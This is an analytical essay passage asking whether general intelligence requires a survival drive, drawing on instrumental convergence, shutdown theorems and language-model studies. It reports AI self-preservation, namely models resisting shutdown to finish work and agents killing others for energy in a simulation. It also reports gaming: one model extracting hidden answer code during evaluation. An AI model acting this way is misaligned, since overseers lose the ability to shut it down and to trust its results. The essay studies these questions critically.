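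The threat of death complicates the comparison because it changes what an agent experiences. Mortal agents might avoid dangerous places and so see less of the world, or hunger might push them to explore more of it. To test whether these experiences explain the benefit of having to survive, the experimenters could record everything the mortal agents saw and did, then train new networks on the recordings to predict what happened next, without any reward for surviving. If the new networks did as well as the mortal agents on the unfamiliar tasks, the benefit would come from the experiences, and engineers could look for other ways to provide them.

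## Whether instrumental convergence on survival supports the argument

An experiment that compares agents rewarded for surviving with agents rewarded only for collecting materials has to make the collectors immortal. Otherwise, the collectors would also have a reason to avoid death, because dead agents can't collect anything.

The instrumental convergence thesis generalises this point. It holds that agents with very different final goals (the things they pursue for their own sake) will share some of the means to them, such as staying in operation. On this thesis, the wish to survive results from having goals and intelligence. The thesis is therefore not good support for the claim that general intelligence requires a survival drive, because the survival argument depends on that wish being a cause of intelligence.

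### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a talk he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because being off means playing no more chess, which is a very bad outcome by its own standards. It will also try to improve itself, take resources, and break into other machines to copy itself. Omohundro thought this would hold whether engineers built the robot from neural networks, genetic algorithms or anything else, as long as it chose the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

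Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the usual form of the thesis, which is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because achieving them would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

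Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future has a reason to survive, because it can probably help achieve the goal if it is still around later. Humans often seem to value survival for its own sake as well. Bostrom points out that an AI need not, and that it could still protect itself if it didn't.

He also disliked the word "drive". Most adults file tax returns because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with their other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. If instrumental convergence holds, a chess robot will want to survive in roughly the way that people want to file their taxes.

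### The wrong direction for the argument

The instrumental convergence thesis starts with an agent that already has a goal and is intelligent enough to work out what would help achieve it. Bostrom adds that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their reasons to survive. Step 3 of the survival argument makes the reverse claim, that wanting to survive makes an agent learn every kind of skill. We can't infer this from the fact that skilled agents want to survive.

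Bostrom pairs instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If he is right, the drive claim is false as a claim about final goals. But he argues for the thesis only briefly, and it concerns which minds are possible, not whether anyone could train a sand counter until it became generally intelligent.

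Even if every general intelligence will have at least an instrumental interest in surviving, that is a weaker claim than saying the interest is necessary for producing intelligence. The interest could result from intelligence, just as heat results from running a car engine.

The thesis does offer one route to greater intelligence, because Bostrom's list of instrumental goals includes it. An agent that wants to survive has a reason to become more intelligent, but so does an agent that wants to play chess. Bostrom also describes cases where this reason disappears. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests the part of its brain it no longer needs. An agent with reliable advisers might also need little intelligence of its own. So pursuing survival can favour less intelligence when thinking uses a lot of resources and survival is easy.

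### How much survival is worth to an agent

A short calculation shows when an agent with some other goal should care about surviving. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step it is running. It discounts the future by a factor *γ* of 0.99 per step. If its chance of surviving each step is *s*, the expected value of its future is

*V* = 1 + *γs* + (*γs*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *γs*)

With *s* at 0.90, this is 1 / (1 − 0.891), or about 9.2, and with *s* at 0.99, it is 1 / (1 − 0.9801), or about 50. Becoming better at surviving therefore makes the agent's future more than five times as valuable, whatever the agent earns its reward for. Even if protecting itself took half its time, so that it earned only 0.5 per step, its future would still be worth about 25. Protection is worthwhile unless it leaves the agent with less than about 18% of its earnings.

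In Go, no move changes whether the program keeps running, so the program gains nothing by trying to survive. An interest in survival can arise only where an agent's actions affect whether it survives, and that depends on the agent's environment rather than its ancestry.

How much an agent would give up to improve its chance of survival also depends on its patience. If it discounts the future by a factor of 0.5, the same improvement raises the value of its future from 1.8 to 2.0, so it would give up very little for it.

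The goal also has to depend on this particular agent. If a robot's goal is a clean kitchen and an equally good replacement is ready to take over, switching the robot off does not set back that goal. Bostrom similarly argues that software agents that can easily copy themselves or change bodies may care little about preserving any one copy and much more about whether future versions keep their goals.

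### Could practice at surviving teach everything else?

A defender can still use the thesis to argue that practising survival prepares an agent for tasks it has never met. If surviving helps with almost every goal, then so do the skills that help an agent survive. Someone who has lived in a forest for years has learned to predict the weather, make tools and judge whether strangers are trustworthy, which are all useful elsewhere. This argument also explains why training for survival might produce more general abilities than training on Go, since surrounding stones helps with few other goals.

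Longer life isn't enough by itself, though, because it doesn't make an agent able to do a task. For an agent that earns *r* per step, the value of its future is *r* / (1 − *γs*). Raising *s* from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies that value by about 5.5, but if *r* is 0 because the agent can't do the task, the value is still 0.

The repair therefore needs a further premise, that the skills which raise *s* also raise *r*. Instrumental convergence doesn't provide it, because survival can be useful for a goal without requiring the same skills as the goal. How much the skills overlap depends on the environment. Networks that survived in Pong by stalling learned little beyond returning the ball, and walkers with a large survival bonus neglected their other rewards. The overlap might be much greater in a varied and dangerous environment where agents have to outwit one another.

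Bostrom's list of instrumental goals also includes gathering resources and improving technology. If practice at surviving prepares an agent for almost any goal, practice at these should do so for the same reason. An engineer could reward agents for building up a business in a simulated economy without ever threatening their existence. The repaired argument therefore gives a reason to include survival among an agent's training tasks, but it doesn't show that survival is necessary.

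Better evidence for instrumental convergence would weaken the claim that intelligence has to come from replicators. If almost any goal in a complex world gives an agent an interest in surviving, nobody has to breed self-copying agents to produce that interest. An agent rewarded for thirty years of harvests must avoid destruction for thirty years, so it would get the same practice at surviving as a replicator. Omohundro's chess robot even copies itself, but it does so as a means of playing chess.

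A defender of the argument might correctly answer that an instrumental interest in survival arises too late to guide an agent's earliest learning. A chess robot has to understand what an off switch does before it can try to avoid being switched off, whereas natural selection gives a newborn animal hunger and fear before it understands anything. But homeostatic rewards can guide early learning, and they don't require replication.

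### A theorem about shutdown

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the thesis on a mathematical footing in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their theorem in detail. Their model consists of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A simplified version of their example has a starting point with two doors:

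- Start → shutdown. The agent stays there for ever.
- Start → room A ⇄ room B. The agent can stay in either room or move between them, but it can't return to the start.

Suppose the rewards per step are 1, 2 and 3, and we don't know which place has which. There are six possibilities:

| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Where a patient agent ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
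| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Room B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room A |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Room B |

The agent avoids shutdown in four of six cases. With ten connected rooms, a patient agent would choose shutdown in one of eleven cases.

This is the sense in which "most reward functions" favour staying on. If you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the door with more options as favour the other door. Turner and colleagues prove this for every discount rate, provided that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. Here, staying in room A for ever is a copy of staying shut down for ever. The two counts can be equal when the agent is impatient. With a discount factor of 0.4, the agent in the fourth row would choose shutdown, because the later reward in room B doesn't make up for the step in room A needed to reach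 it, and each door would then be favoured in three cases.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state *s*, meaning how well placed an agent in that state is to achieve a range of goals:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × 𝔼[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the discounted total reward a perfect agent would earn starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and 𝔼 averages over the rewards the states might have. In the example, shutdown has a power of 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. Room A has a power of about 2.7, because the agent there can choose the better of two rooms.

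The theorem concerns optimal policies, which earn the most reward possible. An agent following one already knows what every action leads to and never makes a mistake. The theorem doesn't describe how training could produce that competence, and a half-trained agent might choose shutdown by accident. This is the theorem's main limitation as support for the survival argument, which is about how competence arises.

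We also learn little about which reward functions a real agent will have by counting the possible ones. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but his upbringing made him very unlikely to end up with it. He adds that the count depends on how we define the states. Suppose we replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states where the agent harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favour going there. A sensible agent might treat all those states as equivalent, but then the number of states no longer predicts its choice, so the original count no longer supports the claim that agents will avoid shutdown.

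Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) tried to extend the result to trained agents. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to perfect behaviour in the situations the agent has met, whatever rewards it gives in new situations. For each reward function that favours shutdown, there is an equally likely one that swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. Under the swapped function, a patient enough agent gets more reward by avoiding shutdown. With enough such states, the probability that the agent accepts shutdown becomes arbitrarily small.

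Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because it leaves out how learners generalise. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never met one. He accepts a more modest worry, that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests.

### Do random desires favour survival?

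In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis on Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires as a score for every way the world might turn out, and draws the scores at random. Every outcome has the same expected score, a score is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and each outcome's score is independent of the others.

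Under these conditions, Sia is as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse. Suppose the average score is 5, and one possible Sia gives survival 7 and destruction 4. Reflecting her scores around the average produces an equally likely Sia who gives survival 3 and destruction 6. Every Sia who prefers survival has an equally likely counterpart who prefers destruction, so if those are the only two options, her chance of choosing survival is one half.

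Gallow does find some biases when Sia has more than two options or makes a series of choices:

- She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.
- In many decisions, she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them.
- She is more likely to make choices that give her further choices later.

The last of these explains why Gallow and Turner seem to disagree. In the two-door example, random desires make one of the two rooms better than shutdown two times out of three, which matches Turner's count. But Gallow argues that a bias towards further choices isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing her. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, she is much more likely to play, because playing can lead to many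 more choices. This bias favours survival only when survival is the option with more choices after it.

Gallow's result is strong evidence against the idea that reason alone pushes almost any possible agent towards survival. It is weaker evidence about the agents people are likely to build, because people don't choose an agent's goals at random. Gallow acknowledges that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task, though he sets this aside. Most tasks people care about don't get done when the agent is off, and the calculation with 9.2 and 50 still applies to a lasting task. But an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, has no reason to spend time making itself cleverer or richer first.

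This narrower thesis is less useful for repairing the survival argument. If survival helps only with lasting tasks that the agent must do itself, practice at surviving prepares an agent for many human purposes, but not for almost every goal it could have.

### What would help and what an agent will do

Thorstad divides Bostrom's thesis into the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving many goals and the claim that many agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the law. Similarly, Gallow says being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take.

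An agent could therefore benefit from staying on and still let people switch it off. If it values its future work at 50 but counts disobeying a shutdown request as a loss of 60, it will comply. The calculation of survival's value included only one goal, so we can't use it to predict what an agent with several goals will do.

Elliott Thornley replies to this kind of optimism with a formal model in which an agent can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it itself. Thornley proves from six assumptions that the agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. Most of the assumptions are standard principles of rational choice. The most contentious is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

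Thorstad answers with a story about his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog wants to eat the thing at first, but prefers to drop it after hearing the command. A shutdown request could change an agent's preferences in the same way, partly because the request is evidence that continuing may be harmful. Suppose the agent expects to gain 50 by continuing, but after the request it thinks there is a 10% chance that continuing will cause a disaster, which it values at −1,000. Continuing is now worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55, so the agent prefers to stop.

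This works only if the agent cares about the disaster or about what people want. Thorstad thinks those who expect advanced agents to resist shutdown have to show that the agents will lack such concerns, but people who rely on the agents to stop would also want evidence that the agents have these concerns. Some language models have kept working after a warning that they would be shut down, though Thorstad considers the tests too limited to support strong conclusions.

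Whoever is right about shutdown, both sides are discussing what an agent does with abilities it already has. A more direct test of whether survival matters for learning is to train agents to be indifferent to how long they run and see whether they still acquire skills. Thorstad describes such an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026). Their agents move around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that makes the game longer. Training rewards them for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they have, while varying how long they run. The measure of indifference is

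Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*)

where Pr(*l*) is the chance that the agent's behaviour leads to a game of length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that produces each half the time scores 1, the maximum. An agent that always extends the game scores 0.

The agents came close to the maximum scores for both neutrality and collecting coins within a given game length. So an agent can learn a skill without learning to prolong its own operation, at least on a small grid. But Thorstad points out that neutrality can reduce how much an agent collects. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 99, an ordinary agent extends the game and collects 99, while a neutral agent averages 50. A defender of the survival argument could fairly cite this as a case where an interest in continuing helps. But that interest helps the agent get more done, and the neutral agents had still learned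 to collect coins without it.

### Survival as an end in itself

Under instrumental convergence, survival is a means to other goals, but the drive claim is about agents for which survival is a goal in its own right. Freestone claims that self-perpetuation is the only real goal. If so, playing chess either serves the chess robot's continued existence or isn't really a goal.

This has some merit as a prediction about which agents we will find, because agents whose goals lead them to destroy themselves soon disappear, and those that have lasted a long time will mostly have goals compatible with lasting. But proxy goals are often compatible with lasting too, without being goals to survive. Parents sometimes die to save their children. We could say that their genes perpetuate themselves through the children, but the parents wanted the children to live. If we redescribe every such case as self-perpetuation,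 the claim becomes true by definition, like Lee's claim that intelligence serves self-replication.

Training could also turn survival from a means into an end by mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses systems that learn a reward function from people's choices. People often choose something for what it will lead to. A person who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. A system that ignores this reason will conclude that the person enjoys vegetables.

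Suppose people compare two short videos of a cleaning robot. In one, it cleans two rooms and ends with a flat battery. In the other, it cleans one room and ends fully charged, ready to clean ten more. In Marklund and colleagues' model of choice, people add the reward in the video to the value of its final state. The videos therefore score 2 + 0 and 1 + 10, and most people choose the charged robot. A common method of learning rewards assumes that people judged only what happened in the video, so it would infer that being charged is valuable in itself. A robot trained on that reward might stay on its charger and let the rooms get dirty.

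Marklund and colleagues show that even a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous. Their example has three states: an ordinary state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and the end it leads to, which has a large reward. After reaching the end, the agent returns to the ordinary state and usually waits a long time before it can reach the means again. Suppose the end has a reward of 100 and the agent gets from the ordinary state to the means about once every 100 steps. Repeating the whole cycle then yields an average reward of 0.97 per step. But if the learned reward for the means is mistakenly 5, staying there appears to yield 5 per step and continuing only about 1, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

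Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent with a learned reward stopped on the top rung and stayed there.

Marklund and colleagues also apply their analysis to shutdown. If people want an agent to shut down, the learned reward may also give it credit for steps towards shutting down, and the agent may stay on to keep earning that credit. They describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, but survival is still a means of earning credit. The robot that values its own charge comes closer to treating survival as an end, because its learned reward directly credits a condition it needs to keep operating.

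An agent could therefore acquire something like a survival drive without ancestors that had to survive, which counts against the selection claim. This also gives the drive claim little support, because the agents in these examples do less once they value the means for its own sake. Rewarding a means can speed up learning, as proxy goals do, but the benefit disappears if the agent stops once it has achieved the means.

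## Language models, which were not trained to survive

A robot that learns to value its own battery charge accidentally acquires something like a survival drive. Language models are a test of whether general intelligence needs such a drive. They can do a wider range of tasks than any earlier machine, and no stage of their training rewarded them for staying in operation or leaving copies. If they are generally intelligent, or become so through more training of the same kind, the selection claim is false.

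### What the training scores

Training begins with prediction. Engineers collect a huge amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −ln *p*

where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Suppose the text is "The fox ran into the wood". If the network gave "wood" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. With a probability of 0.5, the loss would have been only 0.7.

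A network with only this training may respond to a question with more questions, since questions often come in lists. Engineers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers. Then people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Engineers also reward recent models for correct results on tasks with checkable answers, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests.

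Companies also test different versions of a model on many users and keep the ones people use most. Karpathy thinks this is why models flatter their users.

None of these scores depends on how long the network exists or how many copies of it there are. The loss for "wood" is the same whether the company deletes the network the next day or runs it on a million machines. The network also can't die during training. After a mistake, training changes some of the network's numbers and then gives the same network the next example.

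Training a model on tasks can still indirectly reward it for staying in operation, just as rewarding a warehouse robot for moving boxes also rewards it for not breaking its arm. A model that crashes its own computer halfway through a programming task gets no reward. But people chose this reward, and they give it for finishing the program rather than for staying in operation.

### How much the models can do

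METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For example, if a model completes 90% of the tasks that take an expert one hour, 50% of those that take five hours, and 10% of those that take thirty, its horizon is five hours, however quickly the model works.

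*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The tests are software tasks, and few are very long, so the figure for Opus 4.6 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Newer models have been harder to measure. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

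METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

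Success rates on real work are lower than METR's horizons might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the company's research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures imply a 50% horizon of about two to four hours, or a little less. The comparison with Opus 4.6's 12 hours is rough, because the models and tasks differ. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks generally overstate what AI can do, because they favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark.

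ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a test of general intelligence, since it measures how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar puzzle worlds. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when run with specialised software that rival developers can't use, and 62.7% with the neutral software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models. The foundation, which runs the test, also found that Astra used fewer actions than the human benchmark on 96% of levels.

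Both tests used the same model, so better software around it could supply much of what it lacked in the weaker set-up. Neither set-up required the model to have a stake in its own survival.

### Is this general intelligence?

When Astra launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, called it the best model the foundation had tested, but denied that its score on the foundation's puzzles proved general intelligence. The puzzles follow fixed rules in a closed world, unlike many real problems.

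Astra's other results are uneven. OpenAI reported that it scored 98% on a set of expert-level mathematics problems but only 41.4% on a test of multistep business tasks. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noticed that OpenAI revised some of its published scores after the launch. They suspected the company of repeating tests with small changes to get the highest possible scores.

The best language models have less general intelligence than a capable person, who can take over an unfamiliar job and keep getting better at it for years. But they have far more than AlphaZero, AdA or any program evolved by survival selection. The comparison with these programs is unfair, because language models had much more computation and a vast amount of human writing to learn from. Still, training without survival selection has produced much more general intelligence than many people once expected.

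A defender of the survival argument can reply that a survival drive would supply what language models still lack. Two well-known criticisms of language models might support this reply.

### Would the threat of death make ability more even?

Karpathy connects the uneven abilities of language models with the fact that failure doesn't kill them. Rivals and predators keep testing animals in different ways, and a serious weakness can be fatal. Being unable to count the r's in "strawberry" isn't fatal to a model, so that weakness can remain.

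OpenAI's figures can illustrate his point. In October its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, an average of 46%. But if failures were independent, an agent that had to succeed at one task of each kind to stay alive would survive only 7% of the time (0.79 × 0.35 × 0.25).

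Suppose engineers could raise one of these rates by ten percentage points. The average would rise by the same amount whichever rate they chose, but the chance of survival would rise to 7.8% if they improved the strongest skill and to 9.7% if they improved the weakest. Having to pass every test therefore puts more pressure on the weakest skill than a reward for the average does.

However, the extra pressure comes from multiplying the scores, which an engineer can do in a reward function without anything dying. Animals also only need to be good at what affects their survival and reproduction. Many people live long lives without being able to multiply four-digit numbers in their heads, and foxes survive without being able to count the letters in a word. Death would even out a model's abilities only if the model's survival depended on all of them.

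In an interview that Willison (2025) quotes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy describes language models as "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because engineers train them to imitate people instead of evolving them. He thinks engineers should make models more like animals over time, but he doesn't conclude that they should copy evolution. The shortcomings he lists there include trouble using computers and forgetting what people tell them, and engineers could work on either without giving a model a fear of death.

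### Goals and learning from experience

In a 2025 interview, Richard Sutton argued that language models lack goals and do not learn from experience.

The point about goals is most convincing for a network that has only learned to predict text. Unlike a fox catching a rabbit it wants, a network predicting the next word in a finished book changes nothing in the world. But models can also be trained on tasks whose results can be checked, and rewarded for succeeding. A model trained this way can try one way of fixing a program and, if that fails, try another. It adapts its behaviour to get the program working, even if we may hesitate to say that it wants this. People set the goal, as they did for AlphaGo Zero.

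Whether the models learn from experience depends on what we count as learning. The connections in a model's network normally stay fixed after training, so later mistakes don't change them. Within a single task, though, the model can use what has already happened. AdA learned new games this way, and Astra had to discover how unfamiliar puzzles worked to solve them efficiently.

This kind of learning disappears at the end of the task unless the model or the software around it saves notes, and habits from training can override it. Karpathy found that coding agents kept misunderstanding an unusual program of his because they expected it to follow common patterns. A human colleague might make the same mistake at first, but would probably stop after a few corrections and still remember them the next week.

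If Sutton is right, general intelligence needs lasting goals and continual learning, which current language models lack. An agent could have both without a survival drive. For example, it could keep learning for years with the sole goal of increasing the size of a harvest. Sutton's proposal, the "era of experience", uses rewards based on measurable results.

### What the models inherit from people

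A more serious objection is that language models got their intelligence from text written by people, whom selection for survival produced. Descriptions of how to find water, treat a wound or spot a liar contain lessons that humans learned through great hardship. If Pope is right that culture accounts for much of human generality, a model that learns from our writing gets much of what made us general without repeating our history.

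This is true, and it limits what we can conclude from language models. Nobody has trained a system this general without human text, so we don't know whether training on designed rewards alone could produce one. Ineffable Intelligence is trying to find out.

It doesn't follow that the machine itself needs a survival drive. Sailors risked drowning to find out where the rocks were, but someone who studies their chart at home can learn this without the danger or the fear. Likewise, a model can learn from a story that thin ice breaks, even though it has no body to fall through. The danger explains why people wrote the information down, but the information is just as useful to a reader who was never in danger.

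A defender could instead argue that language models borrow their intelligence from people and so can only recombine what people know, while discovering something new takes an agent with its own stake in the world. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample in Go, since it had no such stake and still found moves that no human had known. Language models also train partly on tasks that reward a correct result, even if no person would have reached it in the same way.

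The results on judgment give this version of the objection some support. Models did poorly at designing tests for AI systems, where there is no quick way to check an answer. But survival wouldn't be a good check either. A scientist who survives another year learns almost nothing from that about whether she chose the right research question.

Text could pass on human goals as well as human knowledge. Novels, diaries and news reports are full of people who want to live, and a model that predicts such writing has to predict what they will do. The model might behave as if it wanted to survive, even though no one trained it to.

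### Killing for energy in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for such behaviour in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. Their agents live on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying still uses 1. A food source provides 50, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can send messages, share energy, kill others for their energy, or reproduce, which uses 150 units.

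A language model controls each agent. At every step it receives a written description of the agent's surroundings, along with its own notes from the last three steps, then writes down its thoughts and chooses an action. The instructions don't tell it to stay alive, but they explain that agents die without energy and can get more by killing another agent.

When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without anyone asking them to. Their numbers grew exponentially, which made the experiment expensive, so Masumori and Ikegami didn't repeat it with other models.

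They then ran two harsher tests on eight models. In one, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In the other, the instructions told an agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps, but the only way there crossed a poison zone that would soon kill it. The results were:

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Followed the order to cross poison |
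|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The sharing rates are for the version that did not mention a game. When the route to the treasure was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini obeyed every time. GPT-4o-mini obeyed only half the time, so its later refusals may have had little to do with the poison.

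Masumori and Ikegami conclude that human text gives language models survival habits that evolution produced in people. But the samples are small. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages and spreads they report for sharing match six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials normally and in one of six when told the scenario was a game. Even if mentioning a game had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

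The results also don't look like a single survival drive that varies in strength between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed the other agent in half the trials but always crossed the poison when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross the poison but usually gave energy away when both agents were about to starve. GPT-4.1 never attacked the other agent or refused to cross the poison.

GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Masumori and Ikegami describe as larger models, all crossed the poison every time. If general intelligence required a survival drive, we might expect more capable models to be more careful to avoid death. We don't see that in this test, though eight models from 2025 or earlier are not enough to answer the question.

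A model that refuses to cross the poison isn't clearly choosing survival over the task, either. It could reasonably expect to die before reaching the treasure, in which case crossing would achieve nothing. GPT-4.1 averaged 6.7 steps of progress in the poison test, compared with 14 on the safe route, perhaps because the poison killed it on the way.

### Imitation or finishing the job?

In a study that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that three leading models usually kept working on a set of maths problems after learning that they were about to be shut down. A clear instruction to allow the shutdown almost eliminated this behaviour in two of the models, but not in Grok 4. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated it entirely in the three models they tested by giving clearer instructions or explaining the reason for the shutdown.

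The attacks in the simulated world and the resistance to shutdown may have different causes. Nobody gave the starving agents a task, so they can't have killed to finish one. Imitation is a better explanation, because the models learned from many survival stories, and a description of two starving creatures, one of which could kill the other, reads like the beginning of one. One agent's message read, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings."

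Imitation would also explain why a sentence about a game might change the models' behaviour, since the sentence suggests a different kind of story. Masumori and Ikegami instead think GPT-4o's attacks became rarer because it had previously treated the danger as real. Both explanations fit the result, because someone who really wanted to live would also worry less about dying in a game.

The models in the shutdown study had unfinished work, so they could have been trying to complete it. This would be a small case of instrumental convergence, in which staying on is a means to another goal. Thorstad doesn't find the result surprising, because the models had a task and no indication that shutting down would do anything except interrupt it.

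The effect of clearer instructions supports this explanation. If a model resists because it is unclear which instruction takes priority, stating the priority should change its behaviour. That would not remove a survival drive as a reason to resist, although a stronger drive to follow instructions could outweigh it.

Neither study tests whether a model still protects itself after it has finished its task. If models resisted shutdown even then, the goal of finishing the task could not explain it. Researchers would still have to rule out that the models were imitating stories about machines facing death, for example by checking whether they still resisted when the wording no longer resembled such a story.

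### Could competition breed selfish AI?

Selection could also explain survival-like behaviour, if models that protect themselves are more likely to spread. It probably doesn't explain the results so far, because customers don't choose chatbots based on whether they kill other agents in a grid simulation. But in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects selection to make future AIs selfish.

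He starts from three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. None of these requires genes or even ordinary reproduction. He argues that AI systems will meet all three, because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

Hendrycks then argues that selfish systems will spread fastest. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends this. A lion that kills another male's cubs doesn't have to know that this will help its genes. Among AIs, if one company orders its AI never to break the law and another only orders its AI not to get caught, the second AI will have more options. It will therefore tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. AIs that persuade their owners never to switch them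 off will also last longer.

He also points to the Price equation, which describes how selection changes a population. If copies are exact, it reduces to

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

Here *z* is some trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. Suppose half of all AI systems resist being switched off (*z* = 1) and the other half don't (*z* = 0). If the resisters leave 1.2 copies each on average and the others 0.8, the covariance is 0.1 and average *w* is 1, so the share of resisters rises from 50% to 60%. If buyers avoid resisters, and the resisters therefore leave 0.4 copies each while the others leave 1.6, the covariance is −0.3 and the share falls from 50% to 20%.

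We therefore can't tell from the equation whether selection will favour selfishness. Boudry and Friederich make a similar objection in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development may meet Hendrycks's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. They argue that the important difference is who controls reproduction, and that as long as people decide which AIs to copy, AI development is more like domestication than evolution in the wild.

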